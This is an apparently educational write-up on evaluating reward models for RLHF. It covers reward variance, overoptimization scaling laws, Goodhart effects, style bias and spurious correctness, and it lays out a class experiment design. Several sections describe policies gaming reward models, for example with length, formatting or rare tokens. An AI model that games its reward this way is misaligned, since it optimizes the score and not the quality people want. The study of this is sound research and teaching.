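Suppose a policy can give four answers to a prompt and nearly always gives one of the two worst. The last two columns show the gradient of the expected score with respect to each answer's logit, the raw number that the policy converts into a probability. This gradient is the answer's probability times the difference between its score and the expected score.

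| Answer | Probability | Score, model A | Score, model B | Gradient, model A | Gradient, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.51 |
| Second worst | 0.49 | 0.05 | 2 | −0.01 | +0.47 |
| Second best | 0.01 | 2 | 3 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Best | 0.01 | 3 | 2.9 | +0.03 | +0.02 |

Model A orders all six pairs correctly and has a variance of 0.13. Model B swaps the top two answers, so it orders five of the six pairs correctly, and has a variance of 1.05.

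Under model B, training immediately moves probability from the worst answer to the second worst. Under model A, training slightly lowers the probability of the second-worst answer too, because the two rare answers raise the average score to 0.07, above that answer's 0.05. If the answers' true qualities are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the policy's expected quality at first rises about 30 times as fast under model B as under model A.

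With enough training and no KL penalty, model A still produces the better policy, which settles on the best answer while model B's settles on the second best. Model A is also at least as good for best-of-N sampling, which depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, which fits the stronger link between accuracy and best-of-N results.

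Variance can also mislead. Multiplying model A's scores by three raises its variance to 1.13, above model B's. But the gradient on the second-worst answer is still slightly negative, and expected quality still rises about ten times more slowly than under model B. Nearly all of model A's variance comes from answers the policy rarely writes.

### What the variance experiments found

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They relabelled UltraFeedback's preference pairs with it and trained five reward models on different mixtures of data. Some pairs contained answers from Pythia-2.8B, the policy they planned to train, and the rest contained UltraFeedback's original answers. They also built an artificial reward model with perfect accuracy and low variance by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts.

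| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% policy answers | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% policy answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% policy answers | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% policy answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Artificial, perfect order | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
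| True reward (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The variances are comparable across reward models because the team first divided each model's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 answers to 500 prompts. A variance of 0.256 therefore means only about a quarter of the variation in ArmoRM's scores is between answers to the same prompt. The rest is between prompts, which doesn't help a policy choose an answer.

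The experiments used RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each sampled answer with others to the same prompt and needs less computation than PPO. The artificial reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. In the first couple of epochs, training with one of the trained reward models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward directly. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell.

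After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with a reward model's variance, −0.51 with its accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers, and 0.94 with an average of the two. These figures are based on six reward models, including the artificial one, and the 95% interval for the 0.83 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. In three variants with a smaller policy, different fine-tuning or a different true reward, the correlation for variance was only between 0.26 and 0.41. The average of variance and accuracy did better, with correlations of 0.29, 0.73 and 0.89.

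A second experiment is closer to the choice a student faces because it uses four public reward models. The table shows how much the true reward rose after two epochs, with each reward model's score on the original RewardBench in brackets.

| Policy | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) | RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B SFT | 0.108 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.148 |
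| Pythia-2.8B SFT | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.140 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-1B SFT | 0.274 | 0.320 | 0.280 | 0.278 |
| Llama-3.2-3B SFT | 0.243 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.272 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.124 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.099 |

The best reward model depends on the policy, as the theory predicts. For Llama-3.2-1B SFT, a reward model that scores 74.5 on RewardBench works better than one that scores 90.9. But the reward model with the highest RewardBench score is best for four of the six policies, so a student would usually have chosen well here by using the benchmark score.

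RM-Gemma-2B has the highest variance for all six policies, and its own scores rise the most. Yet training with it raises the true reward least for four policies and second least for the other two. High variance only makes a policy learn faster from a reward model, and RM-Gemma-2B's scores are often wrong.

### Does rescaling the scores solve the problem?

GRPO, another common reinforcement learning algorithm, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This seems to remove the problem, because groups with small gaps between scores end up with the same spread as groups with large ones.

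It does in the four-answer example. About 85% (0.98⁸) of groups of eight contain only the two common answers. If each appears four times, model A's scores of 0 and 0.05 become −1 and +1, the same as model B's scores of 0 and 2. When a rare answer appears, model A's scores push the policy strongly towards it. In a group with four copies of the worst answer, three of the second worst and one of the best, the best answer gets +2.65 and the others about −0.4 each. Model A would probably train this policy well with GRPO.

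GRPO's rescaling would also remove most of the artificial reward model's disadvantage. Dividing all the scores for a prompt by 1,000 divides their standard deviation by 1,000 too, so the factor cancels and the reward model should behave almost like ArmoRM. Razin and colleagues didn't test this, since they ran GRPO only with the four public reward models and three of the policies. In those runs, higher variance did not lead to a larger increase in the true reward. GRM-Gemma-2-2B had the lowest variance for all three policies, but produced the largest average gain for two of them and the second largest for the third. The evidence that low variance slows training is therefore much weaker for GRPO than for RLOO.

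Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by one constant is a cruder fix. The team tried it and found the same trends, possibly because the scaling also amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient. In another test, they rescaled each reward model's scores by their average spread within prompts. A reward model's original variance still had a correlation of 0.94 with the rise in its own scores, but only 0.28 with the rise in true reward.

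Rescaling within groups also means that if model A's gap of 0.05 is a random error, GRPO trains on it as strongly as on a real difference.

### Overoptimization

Too much training against a reward model can also make a policy worse. Early in training, a higher score usually means a better answer. Later, the policy starts producing answers that the reward model scores too highly, and true quality can fall while the score keeps rising. Examples in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* include long, confident answers that aren't more helpful, and repeated rare tokens that happen to score well.

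Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge a policy throughout training is expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model instead. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on preference pairs labelled by the gold model, then optimized policies against each proxy and tracked the gold score. Because the gold model defines true quality in this setup, they could measure exactly when a policy stopped improving.

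They fitted a curve for each method, with d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

R is the gain in gold score. The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. Both constants depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of preference data. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1.

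Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-N sampling. The gold score then peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4. The KL divergence is about ln N − (N − 1)/N, so the peak comes at about 148 answers per prompt. Sixteen answers give d = 1.35 and 90% of the maximum gain. With these invented constants, a class project that draws 16 answers would stop well before the peak.

Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy than best-of-n sampling does for the same gain, so one can't compare the two methods by KL divergence alone. The relationship between proxy score and gold score was similar for both. Larger policies gained less from training but overoptimized by about the same amount. A KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given distance, but did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance. This suggests the penalty mostly limits how far the policy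 moves, much like stopping early. According to the forum post *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, the constants also change smoothly with scale.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same problem in DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well when GPT-4's preferences were the gold measure, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-N formula, fitted about as well, so the exact form remains uncertain. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

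Wen and colleagues found that how much the gold score falls when optimizing against a proxy reward model depends partly on which reward model counts as gold. They used best-of-N sampling with up to 1,280 answers per prompt. When the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, the gold score hardly fell with any proxy. When it was trained on data with 15% of the labels flipped, the score fell noticeably with nearly all of them. Pairs of gold and proxy models with similar agreement rates could behave quite differently.

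### How selection favours errors

Overoptimization has a statistical cause. The answer with the highest reward score is probably good, but its score was probably also raised by error in the reward model. Similarly, the student with the highest mark on one short test is probably good but probably also had a lucky day, and will tend to do a little worse next time. Wen and colleagues call this the regressional Goodhart effect, after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it.

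In their model, the reward score is the true quality plus an independent error:

$$r = r^* + z$$

If quality and error both follow normal distributions with mean zero, the expected quality of an answer with score c is

$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid r = c] = c\,\frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma_*^2 + \sigma_z^2}$$

where σ* and σ_z are the standard deviations of quality and error. If they are equal, half of any gain in score is real. With both equal to 1, the best of 16 answers scores about 2.5 above average, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error.

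The same assumptions determine accuracy. Wen and colleagues calculate it numerically, but the integral has a simple solution:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\sigma_z}{\sigma_*}$$

Combining the two formulas shows how much of a gain in score is real at each accuracy.

| Accuracy | Real share of the gain in score |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 65% |
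| 90% | 90% |

A student can't look up a RewardBench score in this table, because the table applies to random pairs of answers from the policy, with labels that are always right. RewardBench's pairs often differ clearly in quality, so a reward model with the same amount of error would have a higher accuracy on them.

Even on suitable pairs, accuracy would be a complete guide only if the assumptions held. Wen and colleagues estimated what share of the gain was real for their own reward models and found several far from the predicted curve. The argument also explains only why quality rises more slowly than the score. Under its assumptions, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so it can't explain why quality fell in some of their experiments. Quality can fall only if the errors depend on the answer. For example, a reward model that overrates length makes larger errors on longer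 answers, and a policy can keep writing longer ones.

### Answers that the reward model hasn't seen

The four-answer example also shows how training can change a reward model's accuracy. Model B misranks only one pair, the two best answers, which are also the starting policy's rarest. They almost never appear together, so Model B is 99.96% accurate on pairs of different answers drawn from that policy. After successful training, the policy might give each of the two best answers 49% of the time and each of the two worst 1% of the time. Model B's accuracy on the new policy's pairs would then be about 8%, although its scores have not changed.

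Accuracy on a benchmark's fixed answers has the same limitation. Of the five reward models in the experiments with Pythia-2.8B, the one trained without any of the policy's answers was the most accurate on UltraFeedback's answers, with 76.2%, but the least accurate on the policy's own, with 58.7%. The one trained only on the policy's answers ranked last on UltraFeedback's answers, with 63.0%, and first on the policy's own, with 66.0%. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers but low accuracy on the policy's own trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, where the policy exploits flaws in the reward.

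But those reward models also had lower variance, so this experiment can't show which property made the policies worse. In one of the smaller variants, the five trained reward models had similar variances, between 0.69 and 0.76. Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers had a rank correlation of −0.77 with the gain in true reward, compared with +0.37 for accuracy on the policy's answers. This supports the idea that the source of the answers matters by itself, but this variant again had only six reward models, including an artificial one with perfect accuracy and low variance.

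Replacing a quarter of the policy's pairs in the training data with pairs from UltraFeedback raised accuracy on UltraFeedback by 10 points and lowered accuracy on the policy's answers by only 0.4 points.

Testing a reward model on the starting policy's answers only partly solves the problem, because PPO soon moves the policy away from those answers. In the study by Wen and colleagues, such a test predicted PPO results only slightly better than RewardBench did, possibly for this reason. Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, deals with the problem more directly.

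### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A reward model can score the better answer higher because of a feature that merely correlates with quality, such as neat formatting. That ranking still counts as correct. But a policy trained on that reward model can then add the formatting to raise its score without improving the answer.

RM-Bench, which Yantao Liu and colleagues released in 2024, tests for style bias using three versions of each right and wrong answer, from short and plain to long and formatted. Comparing every right version with every wrong one gives nine pairs. In the first three, the right answer has the richer style, in the next three the styles match, and in the last three the wrong answer has the richer style. A reward model that always preferred the richer style would get 100% on the first three, about 50% on the next three and 0% on the last three. It would average about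 50%, the same as random guessing, but the separate results would reveal the bias. Skywork's 0.6B reward model does far worse on the last three than on the first three, so it seems to have this bias.

reWordBench, a related benchmark from 2025, rewords or reformats existing items without changing their meaning, so a reward model should still prefer the same answer. Many strong reward models did much worse after these changes, which suggests that they partly relied on surface features of the original text.

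A generative reward model also writes down its reasons, so one can check them. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One answer sympathizes and offers advice in bullet points, and the other lectures about anxiety. The reward model picks the sympathetic answer, but only because bullet points are easier to read. A policy trained on its rewards might learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy.

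To measure how often this happens, the team had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each preference pair, then judge whether the reward model's explanation identified the same deciding factor. They call a correct verdict with the wrong explanation "spurious correctness". Their fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the explanation are correct.

Two reward models with almost equal accuracy differed sharply on this measure.

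| Benchmark | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Correct verdicts with wrong reasons, RRM-32B | Correct verdicts with wrong reasons, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE, human votes | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

(The team split each RewardBench 2 item into three pairs and left out Ties, so these accuracies aren't comparable with leaderboard scores.)

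They then used each reward model to train a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of maths, science, code, instruction following and general chat, but the average score of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed, which a student watching only the reward would have missed.

Lai and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B judges as reward models. Rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding it only when both the verdict and the explanation were right raised accuracy to 76.3% and reduced that share to 29.2%. Policies trained with these two judges averaged 59.4 and 61.7 respectively on eight tests, compared with 53.9 before training. The second policy improved most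 on general chat and was slightly worse than the starting model on several other tests.

Across the reward models tested, accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.37 with the policies' average results, compared with 0.95 for the fidelity score. Most of this difference comes from one model, RRM-32B. The correlations appear to cover seven reward models, and the published scores for the other six are enough to recalculate them without RRM-32B.

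| Benchmark | Accuracy, all | Fidelity score, all | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity score, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The fidelity score still does better on all three benchmarks, but by much less, and six reward models are too few to establish that it is better. The collapse with RRM-32B still matters because a benchmark should help people avoid such reward models, but it is only one failure, and wrong reasons may not be its only cause.

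The test isn't independent either. Lai and colleagues proposed the fidelity score and trained two of the reward models to do well on it. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and judged the reward models' explanations against them, so part of the score may measure agreement with Gemini. When Gemini 3 Pro was the reward model, only 1.6% to 5.6% of its correct verdicts had the wrong reasons, the lowest rates of all the models tested. For RewardBench 2 and PPE, Gemini was also told which answer was preferred before it explained why, and there can be more than one good reason to prefer an answer. The team did compare Gemini's judgments with people's on 53 examples and found high agreement, with an F1 score of 0.90.

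The method doesn't work for the usual student model, which returns a score without an explanation. The closest test for such a model is to change an answer's style but not its content and see whether the preference changes.

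## Testing the prediction in a class project

Most studies of whether benchmark accuracy predicts policy quality used reward models with billions of parameters. A class can run the same test on the much smaller models that its groups have already trained and scored. Each model is one data point that pairs its benchmark score with the quality of the answers it selects.

Little published work covers reward models this small. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) optimized policies against reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and used a gold reward model to measure true quality. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) used reward models built on Longformer, an encoder for long texts, and found that moderately accurate ones produced better policies than the most accurate ones. It measured accuracy by how well the models predicted relevance,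 factuality and completeness on its own tasks, not on a public benchmark. Pan's tiny reward models have RewardBench scores, but she didn't train policies with them. No published study seems to relate a public benchmark score to policy quality for reward models under 1 billion parameters, so a careful class result would be worth keeping.

### The steps

1. The class pools six to eight reward models. Most come from different groups, one is a published model such as Skywork's 0.6B, and one is a control trained on flipped labels.
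2. One group scores all of them on RewardBench 2 with the same code.
3. Everyone writes down a prediction before seeing any policy results.
4. One fixed policy writes 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, and the class saves all 8,000 answers.
5. Every reward model scores the saved answers, which gives a best-of-16 result for each.
6. The class trains the policy with four of the reward models and repeats one run with a different random seed.
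7. The groups measure true quality, plot it, and calculate how well the benchmark scores predicted it.

Qwen3-0.6B, with its reasoning mode off, can serve both as the policy and as the base for every group's reward model. Skywork's 0.6B reward model has the same base, so a mismatch between the policy and a reward model's base can't explain the results.

If every group trains its reward model the same way, the benchmark scores may differ only by chance. The groups should therefore use different datasets, learning rates or amounts of label noise. Wen and colleagues added noise so that training sets with 10% and 30% of their labels flipped disagreed on exactly 20% of the pairs. A class can do this by shuffling the pairs once, then flipping the labels on the first 10%, 20% or 30%. Varying the label noise gives models of graded quality, but real reward models also differ in other ways.

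The control, a reward model trained on fully flipped labels, tests the pipeline. The class should first check that its held-out accuracy is well below 50%, because one of the flipped-label models that Malik and colleagues trained still scored well above chance on RewardBench 2. If the control passes this check but doesn't pick worse answers than a random draw, the class should look for a bug.

A group can sensibly train policies against the control and the ordinary reward models with the highest, middle and lowest benchmark scores. The three ordinary policies can finish in six orders, so a group has a one-in-six chance of predicting the order correctly by luck. These runs can show how training goes wrong, but they can't establish a correlation. On a small budget, RLOO is a better choice than PPO.

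All the runs need the same prompts, learning rate, number of steps and KL penalty. Before training, the class should divide each reward model's scores by their standard deviation over the 8,000 saved answers. Otherwise, using a reward model whose scores are twice as large effectively halves the KL penalty. The class should also decide in advance which checkpoint to compare, since picking the best one afterwards can hide a collapse late in training.

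### Why the policy's answers must vary in quality

A reward model can improve on a random draw only if the 16 answers differ. Suppose each answer to a prompt has the same independent chance of being right.

| Chance that one answer is right | Chance that at least one of 16 is right | Most that selection can add |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 14 points |
| 5% | 56% | 51 points |
| 25% | 99% | 74 points |
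| 50% | almost 100% | 50 points |
| 95% | almost 100% | 5 points |

Very hard prompts are therefore about as useless as very easy ones. The average accuracy across prompts can also be misleading. If a policy always solves half the prompts and never solves the other half, its average is 50%, but every reward model would get the same result with it.

The class should run a pilot and count the right answers for each prompt. Prompts with 0 or 16 right answers don't help compare reward models, so the class can replace them. The final averages then apply only to the prompts that remain, and the report should say so. The policy also has to sample at a temperature above zero, or it will write the same answer 16 times.

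### Choosing the outcome measure

In Countdown, one of the tasks in the Stanford CS 224R project, the policy has to combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A program can check the result, so it doesn't depend on another model's ratings. The standard Countdown score also gives credit for using the right format, which a policy could earn without solving the problem, so a class should count only correct solutions.

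This measure is biased towards whatever a program can check. A reward model might be good at choosing kind or clear replies and still do badly on arithmetic. If the outcome is maths, the Math domain of RewardBench 2 is a fairer predictor than the overall score. The program may also extract answers incorrectly, which is why Malik and colleagues left DROP, a reading test, out of their PPO results. Reading 50 of the answers the program marked wrong will show how often this happens.

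A stronger reward model, called a gold reward model, can score answers to any kind of prompt. Nemotron 70B, which Stanford CS 224R uses for this, came with 100,000 free calls in 2025. All the reward models being tested choose from the same 8,000 answers, so 8,000 calls cover every best-of-N result. Scoring five training runs, with six checkpoints each and 500 prompts per checkpoint, would take another 15,000 calls.

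But a gold reward model has its own biases. If it scores long answers too highly, a student's reward model with the same fault will seem better than it is. Reward models also give slightly higher scores to answers from their own base model, so a Llama-based gold model such as Nemotron may score a policy that writes like Llama a little too highly. The class should compare gold scores only between answers to the same prompt, for example by counting how often the selected answer beats a random one.

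A class without access to a large model can use each of its reward models as the gold model in turn, as Wen and colleagues did. Eight reward models give 56 pairs of gold model and proxy. The results for these pairs aren't independent, because they all come from the same eight models.

A general chat model used as a judge can compare two answers and explain its choice, which makes its mistakes easier to spot. It may favour its own style, longer answers or whichever answer comes first. Ratings from 1 to 10 produce too many ties, so it's better to ask the model to choose between two answers, ask again with the order swapped, and count the pair as a tie if its choice changes.

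For most classes, a checkable task is the best main measure and a gold model is a useful second one. If the two measures rank different reward models first, the report should include both results, not just the more convenient one.

### Best-of-N results for several values of N

The 16 saved answers also give results for smaller values of N. Wen and colleagues used an unbiased estimator for this. With M saved answers to a prompt, the student sorts them by reward score and averages over every possible group of N:

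$$\hat Q_N = \frac{1}{\binom{M}{N}}\sum_{k=N-1}^{M-1}\binom{k}{N-1}\,q_k$$

Here q_k is the true quality of the answer that outscores exactly k others. q_k has this weight because that answer has the top score in a group of N only if the other N − 1 members all come from the k answers it outscores.

Suppose four answers, from lowest to highest reward score, are wrong, right, wrong and right. For N = 2 their weights are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the expected accuracy is (1 + 3)/6, or 67%. For N = 1 it is 50%, and for N = 4 it is 100%.

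```python
from math import comb

def best_of_n(scores, quality, n):
    order = sorted(range(len(scores)), key=lambda i: scores[i])
    total = sum(comb(k, n - 1) * quality[i] for k, i in enumerate(order))
    return total / comb(len(order), n)
```

Averaging this over the prompts for N = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 gives a curve for each reward model. The value at N = 1 must be the same for every reward model, because it involves no selection.

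### Putting best-of-N and trained policies on one scale

Best-of-N sampling changes which answers come out, so one can calculate a KL divergence for it as well as for a trained policy. Let u be the share of the policy's answers that a given answer outscores. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its density is N u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

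$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This comes to 0.64 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at N = 4, 1.84 at N = 16 and 3.17 at N = 64.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. In its example, a policy has two possible answers, each with probability one half. The best of 16 is almost always the better answer, so the true KL divergence is about ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 1.84. The formula's value keeps rising as N grows, but the true divergence never exceeds 0.69.

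The formula works well when the policy rarely repeats itself. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ. For N = 16 and δ = 1/10,000, that is less than 0.05 nats. A paragraph of open-ended text easily meets this condition, but a one-word answer or a short Countdown equation may not. For those tasks, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate based on ε, the policy's probability for the selected answer. With s = (1 − ε)^N, it is

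$$s\left(\ln N + (N-1)\ln(1-\varepsilon) - \frac{N-1}{N}\right) + (1-s)\,\ln\frac{1-s}{\varepsilon}$$

Students average this over the selected answers. In the two-answer example it gives 0.69, as it should.

The same work offers a quick test of the code. The best of N answers can beat one fresh answer at most N/(N + 1) of the time, because each of the N + 1 answers is equally likely to be the best. At N = 16 that is 94%. If the selected answers win only 70% of the time on the reward model's own scores and ties are rare, the selection code is probably wrong. The win rate on the gold model's scores will be lower, and comparing the two rates shows how much of the apparent gain is real.

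For a trained policy, the student has to add up the log-probability differences over all the tokens of each answer. Some training logs report the average per token instead, which is far smaller. If the log-probability of a 200-token answer rises by 0.05 per token, the total is 10 nats. Best-of-N sampling would need roughly 60,000 answers per prompt to reach 10 nats, according to the standard formula.

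A trained policy can therefore end up much further from its starting point than best-of-16 sampling can. To compare them, the student can measure the trained policy's quality at the checkpoint nearest 1.84 nats and again at the end of training. Best-of-16 will often look better at the same KL divergence, so it is more useful to check whether the ranking of the reward models changes between those two measurements.

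### What to plot and log

Each training run needs one graph that plots the reward model's score and true quality against KL divergence. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) contains such a graph from a modest-scale experiment, which used a reward model and a policy with 1.3 billion parameters each, a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, and 15 epochs of PPO. The gold score rose and then fell under standard PPO.

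Plotting results against training steps alone can mislead, because a policy that looks safe after a given number of steps may not have changed enough yet to go wrong. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, most PPO runs lasted 3,000 steps, but the policy changed more slowly with the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, so that experiment also included a run of 6,000 steps.

At every checkpoint, students should also record the average answer length, the share of answers cut off at the token limit, and the reward variance within each prompt. RLOO already samples several answers per prompt, so students can compute the variance without sampling more.

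| Reward score | True quality | Other signs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Length stable | Training is working |
| Rises | Flat | Length grows | The reward model favours long answers |
| Rises, then keeps rising | Rises, then falls | KL divergence large | Overoptimization |
| Flat | Flat | Reward variance near zero | The scores barely separate the policy's answers |
| Flat | Flat | Reward variance normal | The learning rate is too low, or there is a bug |

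These are only starting points, and reading 20 answers from each checkpoint will often settle the matter faster than another graph.

### What six or eight reward models can show

With n reward models and a correlation r, the usual test calculates

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and compares it with the t distribution for n − 2 degrees of freedom. The table gives the smallest correlation that is significant at the 5% level, and roughly how often a class would reach it if the true correlation were 0.6.

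| Reward models | Correlation needed | Chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.81 | 22% |
| 8 | 0.71 | 34% |
| 12 | 0.58 | 54% |
| 16 | 0.50 | 70% |
| 24 | 0.40 | 89% |

Even if the benchmark were a fairly good predictor, a class with eight reward models would fail to show it about two times out of three. A result that isn't significant is therefore very weak evidence that the benchmark doesn't work.

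In this invented example, a class has six reward models of its own, one published model and one control. The control makes the problem harder to see.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 41 | 46 |
| Group 2 | 43 | 44 |
| Group 3 | 44 | 49 |
| Group 4 | 46 | 45 |
| Group 5 | 47 | 50 |
| Group 6 | 49 | 45 |
| Published model | 61 | 50 |
| Control (flipped labels) | 12 | 27 |

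The correlation over all eight models is 0.92, well above the 0.71 needed. Removing the control lowers it to 0.51, with a 95% interval from about −0.40 to 0.91. Removing the published model too lowers it to 0.11. The class has shown that the benchmark can identify a broken reward model, but it has learned almost nothing about whether the benchmark can rank its own six models. A report should include the scatter plot and the correlation with and without the control.

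Students who don't want to rely on the t distribution can use a permutation test. Six reward models have 720 possible orders, so a short program can pair the benchmark scores with the outcomes in every order and count how often the correlation is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

The class should also choose in advance one benchmark score and one outcome for its main test. Otherwise, with six domain scores and three outcome measures, it could pick from 18 correlations.

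The best remedy for a small sample is to pool results across years. Each new class scores the same saved answers, so the policy, prompts and outcome measure stay fixed. Students should subtract each year's average from its scores before combining them. Otherwise, a better base model in the second year could raise both the benchmark scores and the outcomes, creating a correlation that wouldn't help anyone choose between models from the same year. With eight reward models a year for three years, the correlation needed after this adjustment is about 0.42.

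### How much computation it takes

The estimates below assume 0.6B models, texts of about 500 tokens, 60,000 training pairs per reward model and a GPU that sustains 20 trillion operations per second. They allow four hours for each RLOO run of 500 steps with 64 answers per step, about twice the calculated time.

| Stage | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Training eight reward models for one epoch | 24 |
| Running RewardBench 2 on all eight | 1 |
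| Writing and scoring 8,000 answers | 1 |
| Five policy training runs | 20 |
| Total | 46 |

Failed runs could easily double this. In 2025, Stanford CS 224R gave each student $100 in cloud credits, which was expected to cover more than 200 GPU-hours for homework and the project, depending on the GPU. The whole class experiment would fit within one student's allowance. A class with a smaller budget can skip policy training and still get a best-of-N result for every reward model.

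When time for checking answers is limited, adding answers per prompt can be more useful than adding prompts. Wen and colleagues generally found that, for a fixed total number of answers, accuracy predicted policy results better when the test set had more answers per prompt. When the number of human comparisons was fixed instead, the benefit faded quickly for best-of-N sampling and was not significant for PPO.

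### What a grader should credit

Existing course criteria are a useful start but need changes for this experiment. Besides meeting an accuracy threshold, llmsystem projects must show a rise in reward during training and save checkpoints so that a teaching assistant can reproduce the evaluation. The checkpoint requirement is worth copying. A rise in reward shows that the training code works, but reward would also rise if the policy learned to write high-scoring gibberish.

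Stanford CS 224R tells students that they don't need state-of-the-art performance and warns against confusing the highest-performing model with good science, but it also gives extra credit for top places on its leaderboard. A leaderboard bonus would harm this experiment because it would push groups to tune their reward models on the benchmark, and because the class needs some mediocre models to get a range of scores.

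Most of the credit should go to a correct pipeline. The group should be able to show that it reproduced a published score, that the control behaved as expected, that every reward model scored the same answers, and that someone else can rerun the analysis from the saved files. A group can earn full marks for the pipeline even if its reward model came last.

The prediction deserves separate credit, and the project proposal is a good place for it because groups submit their proposals before they have results. A good prediction specifies the benchmark score, the outcome measure, the expected order of the reward models and what result would count against it. "Higher scores will lead to better policies" is too vague. A group should not lose marks for a wrong prediction if it gave sensible reasons.

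The remaining credit should depend on whether the conclusion fits the data. For the invented results above, "RewardBench 2 strongly predicts policy quality (r = 0.92)" should lose marks even though the arithmetic is right. A group should get full marks for writing that the control came last on both measures, that the correlation among the other seven was 0.51 with an interval from −0.40 to 0.91, and that the experiment can't distinguish a useful benchmark from a useless one among ordinary reward models of this size.
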